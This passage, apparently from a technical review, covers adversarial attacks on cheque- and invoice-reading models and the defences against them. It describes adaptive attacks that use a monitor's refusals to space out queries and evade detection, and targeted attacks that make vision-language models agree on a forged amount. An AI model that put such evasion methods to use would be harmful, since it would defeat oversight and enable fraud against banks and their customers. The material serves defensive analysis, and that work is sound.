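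Feng and colleagues confirmed that Blacklight stopped all six standard attacks they tried, on every image. Disguising the queries by slightly rotating, shifting or zooming them usually failed, and never succeeded on more than 33% of images. But each refusal tells the attacker that a query was too similar to an earlier one. Their adaptive method uses the refusals to learn how different queries must be, then spaces the queries of a standard attack that far apart. Against each of the four monitors they tested, on every data set, at least one such attack succeeded on 99% or more of the images. They estimated that the extra queries would cost $1 to $18 on commercial services.

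The data were photographs, faces and malware files. The queries in a search over single pixel flips may be harder to space out, because the search depends on measuring the effect of one small change at a time. This needs testing on documents.

Cheques also make the monitor's task harder because honest submissions can look alike. A company's payroll cheques share a layout, logo and signature, and may differ only in the payee, number and amount. A customer whose first photograph was blurred will send a second picture of the same cheque. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rates of a general class of these monitors, and describes a basic trade-off between catching attacks and raising false alarms. When honest documents are this similar, a monitor has to be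 less sensitive or raise more false alarms.

A monitor cannot detect queries that an attacker makes to a substitute model or a private copy, so the 2019 proposal recommended combining the monitor with a separate defence against attacks that transfer from another model.

### What hidden scores cost an attacker

A supplier can also hide the confidence scores that the search on cheques used. Attacks that use only the final reading get around this by starting from an image that the model already misreads. They then make that image more like the original while the model still misreads it.

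Feng and colleagues tested both kinds of attack against Blacklight, those that use scores and those that need only the final reading. The table compares the most successful attack of each kind among those that aimed for a particular wrong answer. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Images | With scores | Final reading only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 99%, 1,540 queries | 98%, 1,294 queries |
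| Faces (CelebA-HQ) | 100%, 7,719 queries | 93%, 8,931 queries |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 100%, 10,551 queries | 50%, 37,924 queries |

Hiding the scores made almost no difference on small photographs. On ImageNet, it halved the attacks' success rate, and successful attacks took about 3.6 times as many queries. The comparison is rough because the attacks that could see scores limited the change to each pixel, while those that couldn't limited the overall change.

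Hiding confidence scores from the attacker may be more useful to a bank that also applies a confidence threshold. An attack that only reduces the change to the image ends near the boundary between two readings, where confidence is low, and without scores the attacker can't see how far the result is below the threshold. The benefit shrinks if the reply reveals whether the program flagged the document, because the attacker can then look for an image that the program misreads but doesn't flag.

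### A proposal for cheques

The patent application from Balkanski and colleagues combines a check on the image with a check on the queries. Both would run after the two amounts on a cheque match and before the bank approves it, so the bank could keep its existing recogniser.

The first check is a classifier that labels the whole cheque image as genuine or altered. It would be trained on genuine cheques and many altered ones produced with the researchers' own attack. The second check monitors incoming images for sequences that resemble a search for a working alteration. A third model merges the two scores. According to the application, the two checks complement each other because the monitor can stop a search before it succeeds, while the classifier has a better chance against someone who developed the attack on another model and so makes few queries.

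The application gives no test results for either check. Evidence from other systems suggests that the classifier would work best against the attack that produced its training images. The verifier described above accepted 57% of misreadings under one attack but about 95% when the attack changed, and Lu and colleagues found that an earlier detector network was easy to fool with attacks that weren't used in its training.

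False alarms could also be expensive because altered cheques are presumably very rare. Suppose one cheque in a million is altered, and the classifier catches every altered cheque but also flags one genuine cheque in a thousand. People would review about 1,000 genuine cheques for each altered one. At $0.50 a review, catching a $300 fraud would cost about $500.

### Comparing the cheque with the issuer's list

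Under positive pay, a service banks offer mainly to businesses, the issuer sends its bank a list of the numbers and amounts of the cheques it has written. Suppose a company lists cheque 1052 at $401. If the cheque arrives for payment as $701, the bank's program compares the amount with the list and flags the mismatch.

The attacker's search can change only the image, which the company didn't use to make its list. The model may read $701 with a confidence of 0.9999 in both fields, but the list still contains $401. Unlike the second field in a cross-check, the list can match the wrong reading only if the company mistakenly entered the same amount. Better attacks on recognisers don't change this.

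The protection covers only cheques whose issuers send a list. People who write personal cheques generally don't, and many small businesses haven't signed up. A list that arrives late, or contains cheque numbers without amounts, won't reveal a misread amount either. The payee may also deposit the cheque at a different bank, which could credit $701 before the issuer's bank has compared the cheque with its list.

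A hold on the deposit helps with this last problem by delaying access to the money, which gives the issuer's bank time to return the cheque or the issuer time to notice the wrong amount on a statement. Deposit limits reduce the possible loss on cheques that no list covers. If the limit is $500 and an attacker alters a $401 cheque, the bank won't automatically accept a reading of $701 but might still accept $461, so the attacker could gain at most $99. Both measures inconvenience honest customers, who have to wait for their money or take larger cheques to a branch.

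## Confidence and agreement in vision-language document readers

The recognisers described so far choose from a fixed set of digits, words or amounts, and softmax gives each choice a confidence. Many newer document readers are vision-language models, which take a page image and a question such as "What is the total?" and write the answer as text. An operator can still flag doubtful answers or compare several readings, but must first decide what counts as the model's confidence.

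### What can stand in for confidence

*Counterfeit Answers* (Pintore, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes how two such models work. An encoder turns the image into a sequence of numerical features. A decoder then writes the answer one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a digit or part of a word. At each step, the decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score based on the image and the tokens already written. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the model writes the most probable token.

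Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. A common alternative averages their logarithms, so that long answers don't score worse just for being long. Suppose the model writes the amount 401 as three tokens with probabilities of 0.60, 0.99 and 0.99. The product is 0.59, but averaging the logarithms and converting back to a probability gives 0.84, so a threshold of 0.80 would accept the amount even though its first digit has a probability of only 0.60. Each probability also depends on the earlier tokens, so once the model has written a 7, a high probability for the 0 that follows is no evidence that the 7 was right.

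Some commercial services don't return token probabilities. The operator can instead prompt the model for a confidence percentage with each answer, ask the same question several times and count how often the answers match, or compare answers from several different models.

### How well these scores find errors

*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) tested the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4o on fields from DocILE, a collection of real business invoices. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Singapore bank OCBC, tested two other models on DocILE and on advertising order forms. The table gives the AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

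| Model and documents | Token probabilities | Stated percentage | Five runs | Combined checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, invoices | 0.705 | 0.692 | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, invoices | not tested | 0.736 | 0.728 | 0.911 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, invoices | not tested | 0.702 | 0.660 | 0.908 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, order forms | not tested | 0.597 | 0.629 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, order forms | not tested | 0.550 | 0.560 | 0.934 |

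Repeated runs took five times as much computation as a single run and did little better than asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage, and sometimes did worse. Jin and colleagues explain that repeated runs reveal only errors that vary from run to run. If a model misreads a smudged 4 as a 9 every time, all five runs agree on the wrong amount. An adversarial document is likely to cause the same kind of error, because the alteration is present in every run.

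Jin and colleagues also measured what share of fields a bank could accept automatically if it allowed errors in at most 10% of the accepted fields. Using the stated percentage, the bank could accept between 0.1% and 7.0% of fields, depending on the model and documents. Using the five runs, it could accept less than 0.5%. The combined checks, which included a second model's answers, raised this to between 49% and 72%. But a 10% error rate is very lenient for payments. With the invented costs used earlier, the errors would cost $2.50 per accepted field, five times the price of a review. At a 5% limit, the bank could accept 28% to 68% of fields using the combined checks.

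These combined checks add evidence from the page. The program measures how sharp the image is around the value, compares the answer with a conventional OCR program's reading of the same spot, and looks up where the field usually appears on similar documents. It also applies rules such as net plus tax equals gross. A small model trained on past readings combines everything into one probability. Kumar's version also prompts GPT-4o in two ways, by asking for each field and by asking what the document contains. The first prompt tends to produce invented values for missing fields, and the second tends to miss fields that don't stand out, so a disagreement between them can indicate either error.

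Kumar reports 99.1% accuracy on the 80% of fields with the highest scores, but that can't be right as stated. Only about 73% of all the fields were correct, so even if the scores ranked every correct field above every wrong one, accuracy on that 80% would be at most 92%. The 99.1% may be for a smaller group of fields.

Neither study included adversarial documents, and some of the evidence that reveals ordinary errors would not reveal an attack. An altered digit is as sharp as the original and sits where the amount should be. Position and layout accounted for 49% of the influence on Jin and colleagues' combined score, so much of that score would still support the forged reading. Detecting the forgery would depend on the comparison with OCR, the second model and the arithmetic.

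Token probabilities can do much better than they did on invoices. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports an AUROC of up to 0.99 for them on degraded images, while the same models' stated percentages were no better than chance. Token probabilities may do better on degraded images than on invoices because degradation makes a model uncertain about individual characters. On an invoice, a model can copy the subtotal perfectly when asked for the total, and every token will have a high probability.

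With an openly available model, the operator can also use the network's internal activity. In *VERDICT*, Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) used a small model to locate the source of each of another model's answers on the page. They then trained one score for whether the answer was right and another for whether the location was, since either can be wrong alone. For the answers, the small model's output probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.730, and adding its internal activity raised this to 0.914. On shareholding notices, a type of form absent from training, these AUROCs fell to 0.451 and 0.543, close to chance. For the locations, labelling about 120 fields from the new forms restored most of the lost accuracy. A supplier that moves such a score from invoices to cheques would therefore have to test it again.

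### Consensus Entropy

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus Entropy*, use agreement between models instead of any one model's confidence. Their system handles a page as follows:

1. Several vision-language models transcribe the page independently.
2. The program compares every pair of transcriptions, usually by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, relative to their length.
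3. It works out how far each transcription is from the others on average, and combines these values into one score for the page, the consensus entropy. A low score means that the models largely agree.
4. If the score is at or below a limit, typically 0.5, the program merges the transcriptions by a weighted vote. Transcriptions closer to the rest count for more.
5. If the score is above the limit, the program sends the page to a stronger model, along with all the transcriptions, and uses that model's answer.

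Zhang and colleagues say that two identical outputs have an entropy of 0, but their published formula gives 0.69, because it first converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1 and each output gets a share of 0.5. Anyone building on the method should check what the released code computes.

A score designed for whole pages can also be too loose for amounts. Suppose three models read $401, $701 and $701. The two mismatched pairs each differ in one digit out of three, so the average edit distance over the three pairs is 0.22. If the program applied a limit of 0.5 to that average, it would accept the page, and the vote would give $701. For payments, a cross-check that requires an exact match is safer.

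To measure how well agreement identifies bad transcriptions, Zhang and colleagues had people grade transcriptions of 1,000 PDF pages on a four-level scale, from perfect to mostly incorrect. They compared two ways of using the same reference model. As a judge, the model is given the page and the transcription and grades the transcription. Under Consensus Entropy, the model transcribes the page itself, and the program compares the two texts.

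| Reference model | F1 as judge | F1 with Consensus Entropy | Relative gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 48.0 | 20.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 36.1 | 51.3 | 42.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 39.8 | 51.0 | 28.1% |

The abstract's figure of 42.1% is the best of three results, a rise of 15.2 points with the smallest model. The near-perfect band is the most relevant to automatic acceptance, and there the judge did better than Consensus Entropy with two of the three models. With GPT-4o, for example, the judge scored 72.1 and Consensus Entropy 57.3. Consensus Entropy's advantage came from recognising flawed pages.

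On OCRBench, a standard test of text reading marked out of 1,000, the best single model scored 888. The system scored 902 when it merged all the transcriptions without rerouting any samples, and 907 when it also sent 7.3% of samples to the stronger model, so most of the gain came from merging. The share rerouted depends heavily on the documents. On a harder successor test, the system sent about 70% of samples to the stronger model with a more permissive limit of 0.6.

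### When wrong readings agree

The method assumes that correct transcriptions tend to agree while wrong ones differ. Zhang and colleagues base this on the behaviour of 210 models on OCRBench. The assumption is plausible for accidental errors, since a line can be misread in many ways but read correctly in only one. But models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *When VLMs Trust Context*, generated 781 pictures of scenes containing a misspelt word, such as a sign reading "ieopard" beside a leopard. They told 15 models to return only the marked text, but every model corrected the spelling in some of the clear images, from 8% to 59% depending on the model. Each misspelt word has only one conventional spelling, so any two models that corrected the same word gave the same wrong reading, and a cross-check between them would have accepted it.

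Studies of text questions have found similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that models from different companies shared confident errors more often than chance would explain. Both studies used questions with few possible answers, such as multiple-choice tests, where wrong answers are more likely to match than misread amounts are.

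A cheque gives the amount in both words and digits, and each is a strong hint about the other. A vision-language model that sees the whole cheque may use the words to help it read the digits. If it does, the two readings are not independent. Cropping the image to a single field should reduce this. Cheng and colleagues tested cropping on misspelt words, which, unlike amounts, have a correct spelling for a model to restore. Cropping to the misspelt word cut "corrections" from between 9% and 44% to between 2% and 8% in the four models they tried.

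Pairing a vision-language model with a conventional recogniser may also help, because two systems that go wrong for different reasons are less likely to agree on an error. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) changed characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic texts and found that all five vision-language models strayed further from the printed text than either conventional system.

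A targeted attack would remove the assumption altogether, because the attacker chooses one wrong answer, t, for every model:

- choose x′ to maximise the lowest probability that any of the models gives to t, subject to distance(x, x′) ≤ k

If the search succeeds, every model outputs $701. Because the transcriptions are identical, the program accepts the amount without calling the stronger model. If the search succeeds on only some of the models, the transcriptions differ, and the program may send the page to the stronger model. But that model receives the wrong transcriptions along with the image, and they might influence its answer.

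Zhang and colleagues' main paper contains no attack that makes several vision-language models agree on a forged amount. Pintore and colleagues say their method extends naturally to several models at once, but leave this to future work. The closest result is still the 2020 attack on cheque software, which sometimes made two conventional recognisers agree on a wrong amount. How much harder it would be to do this with several vision-language models is therefore an open question.

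There is some evidence that attacks transfer between document models, but not that a transferred attack can produce an answer the attacker chose. Nguyen and Le (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, studied models that take text and its position on the page from a separate OCR program. They shifted the boxes that mark where the text is, moved the pixels inside them and replaced some characters, which assumes that the attacker can tamper with the OCR output as well as the image. On a set of forms, changes designed for one model lowered its F1 by 29 points. The same changes lowered the F1 of an older model from the same family by 56 points, compared with 41 for random changes of the same kind, but lowered that of a model from another family by only 7. The study measured lost accuracy, but not confidence or how many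 errors would pass a threshold.

### Attacks that garble the reading

An attacker who only wants to spoil a transcription has an easier task, but the result is easier to notice. Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *AIRRI*, did this to stop students from copying screenshots of assignments into chatbots. They tested two conventional OCR programs, EasyOCR and Tesseract, and GOT-OCR2, which generates text. One set of changes was plainly visible, with wider spacing, stripes across the page and unevenly dark letters. Another came from ADBA, an attack that alters selected lines and needs access only to the text a program returns.

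The table gives the character error rate, which is the number of character edits needed to correct the output divided by the length of the true text. The last column covers only the attacked lines, which the engines read as separate strips.

| Engine | Unaltered page | Visible changes | ADBA, up to 64 steps of 255 per pixel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EasyOCR | 6.9% | 55.9% | 49.8% |
| Tesseract | 2.3% | 100% | 48.6% |
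| GOT-OCR2 | 30.7% | 48.1% | 57.9% |

With a limit of 16 steps instead of 64, ADBA had almost no effect. Error rates on the attacked lines were 4.3% for EasyOCR, 4.4% for Tesseract and 19.8% for GOT-OCR2, much the same as with a limit of 8. GOT-OCR2 also made few errors when it read the whole page, even at the highest limit. The altered lines were only a small part of the page, and Salaun and colleagues think the model used the surrounding text to repair the damage. Such repair is less likely to work on amounts, because the surrounding text rarely determines a digit.

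Salaun and colleagues counted every kind of error and did not try to produce a particular reading. They also did not measure confidence, apply a threshold or report how often two engines produced the same wrong text. When half the characters in a line are wrong, two engines are unlikely to make identical mistakes, so a cross-check should flag nearly all such pages. The attacker then causes extra reviews but doesn't get a false amount accepted.

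*Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (August 2026) studied an attack that sees only the returned text. It attempted both garbling and forgery on DeepSeek-OCR, a model that writes out whole pages. The pilot covered nine English pages, with changes of at most 8 steps per pixel and up to 181 queries per page. Success required output with a similarity of 0.05 or less to the original reading, where 1 means identical, so less drastic garbling did not count. No page met this standard, but with only nine pages, the true success rate could still be as high as about a third.

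The attack produced severe failures on demonstration pages that the researchers excluded from the pilot's results. On one, the model kept repeating a passage, and the output grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411. A check on output length would catch that. Attempts to insert a chosen text failed. On the Chinese pages selected for this purpose, the output didn't change, and on a demonstration page the model cut its transcription short without writing the requested phrase. DeepSeek-OCR returned no scores to the attacker, and the researchers didn't measure its confidence or apply a threshold.

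### Attacks that forge an answer

Pintore and colleagues did get models to give answers the attackers had chosen, but with full access to the models. They attacked Pix2Struct and Donut, which answer questions about a page without a separate text-recognition step, using 1,000 samples from a collection of real invoices, each with five questions. In one version of the attack, they could change every pixel on the page by up to 8 steps out of 255 for Pix2Struct and 32 for Donut. In the other, they could change pixels by up to 96 steps, but only inside a small square in the bottom right corner. They saved each altered page as an ordinary image file and gave it to an unmodified copy of the model. The attack succeeded if the model's answer matched the target exactly.

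| Model | Whole page, one answer | Corner square, one answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pix2Struct | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Donut | just under 80% | under 20% |

In the corner result for Pix2Struct, the attack left the printed answer untouched. A reviewer comparing the amount on the page with the model's answer would still see the error, but a program that checked for altered pixels only around the amount would miss the attack.

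The target answers were stock phrases such as "No Answer" and "Unclear". Pintore and colleagues argue that the method works for any text, including amounts, but they didn't test amounts. A rule that an amount must be a number would reject "Unclear" but accept a forged $701. Both models are also small and predate the current generation of readers, and they often answered questions about unaltered invoices wrongly. The success rates may not carry over to the models companies use now.

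The study didn't measure the confidence of the forged answers or how many would pass a threshold, and the two attacks probably produce different levels of confidence. Against Pix2Struct, the search kept increasing the probability of the target's tokens, much like a confidence-maximising attack. That objective didn't work well enough on Donut, so the researchers used one that compares raw scores and ignores a token once it ranks first. This is Carlini and Wagner's penalty with κ at 0, so a threshold might flag some of the successful forgeries on Donut. Recording the token probabilities of each forged answer would show how many pass a given threshold.

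Forging several answers on one page was harder. Donut's success rate fell almost to zero when the attack had to produce two chosen answers at once, while Pix2Struct's stayed high for small numbers of answers and then declined gradually. The difference matters for invoices because, if the program checks that the lines add up to the total, an attacker who changes the total must also change at least one line. That check would have stopped nearly every such attack on Donut but far fewer on Pix2Struct.
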